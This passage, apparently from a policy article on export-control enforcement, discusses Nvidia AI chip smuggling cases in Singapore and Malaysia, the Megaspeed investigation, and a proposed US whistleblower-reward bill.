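Singapore has a separate case concerning 917 servers that two companies bought from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that one man, Shi Bingzhe, faces 41 charges, and that the whole case now involves five people and six companies. The average transaction was about 22 servers, or some 180 chips at eight per server, which is well below a threshold of 757 chips. All 41 transactions total more than 7,000 chips. Someone would have had to add up the purchases and notice that the same man was a director of one buyer and chief operating officer of the other.

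Daily location checks would probably have exposed the reported Malaysian scheme as well. Most of these checks are simple, and each concerns only the transferred chips. The cases are a biased sample, though, because investigators can prosecute only the schemes they discover. A smuggler who bribed a real data centre to keep answering checks on behalf of missing chips might never be caught.

### Megaspeed

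The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is much larger and less settled. The US government has not announced any charges against it. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* reports what the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list that June, the same month that BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its then chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

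The suspicion of missing chips comes mainly from Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch quotes. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of 50,000 doesn't show that anyone smuggled them, since some may have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies breaking the rules, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that any left the country.

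A registry would establish how many chips there are faster than two years of investigation. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips are missing, an inspector who picks seven at random from the import records, which the holder must then produce, has about a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip. On 12 November, Megaspeed said that it had hired an American law firm to do a full inventory, but a count that a company commissions itself will convince people only if someone else can test a sample.

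Finding all 136,000 chips in the right racks would not settle the other suspicion, that Chinese companies use them remotely. UA.News cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer. That wouldn't prove an offence, because Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad lawfully before the rule of November 2026, with some exceptions. Investigators need customer files and log-in records to judge this part of the case.

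### Paying people to report smuggling

Diverting servers requires people to pack them, print labels and set up dummy servers, and any of these people could report the scheme. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would have BIS pay them for doing so. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, but it isn't law. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists its latest status as "held at the desk" in the House. A House committee approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

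A whistleblower could receive 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects, according to *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). For a $10 million fine, that is $1 million to $3 million, probably many years' pay for a data-centre technician in Malaysia. The House version, described in PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, requires a fine of more than $1 million, allows people who aren't US citizens to claim, and protects them from retaliation by employers.

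Rewarding whistleblowers could reveal things that no check on a chip would show, such as a false customer file or a plan to move servers after an inspection. But the reward depends on someone paying a fine, and a shell company with no assets can't. US protection against retaliation may also mean little to an employee in Johor. The incentive would therefore be stronger for staff at large American suppliers than for staff at the small foreign companies that appear in many of these cases.
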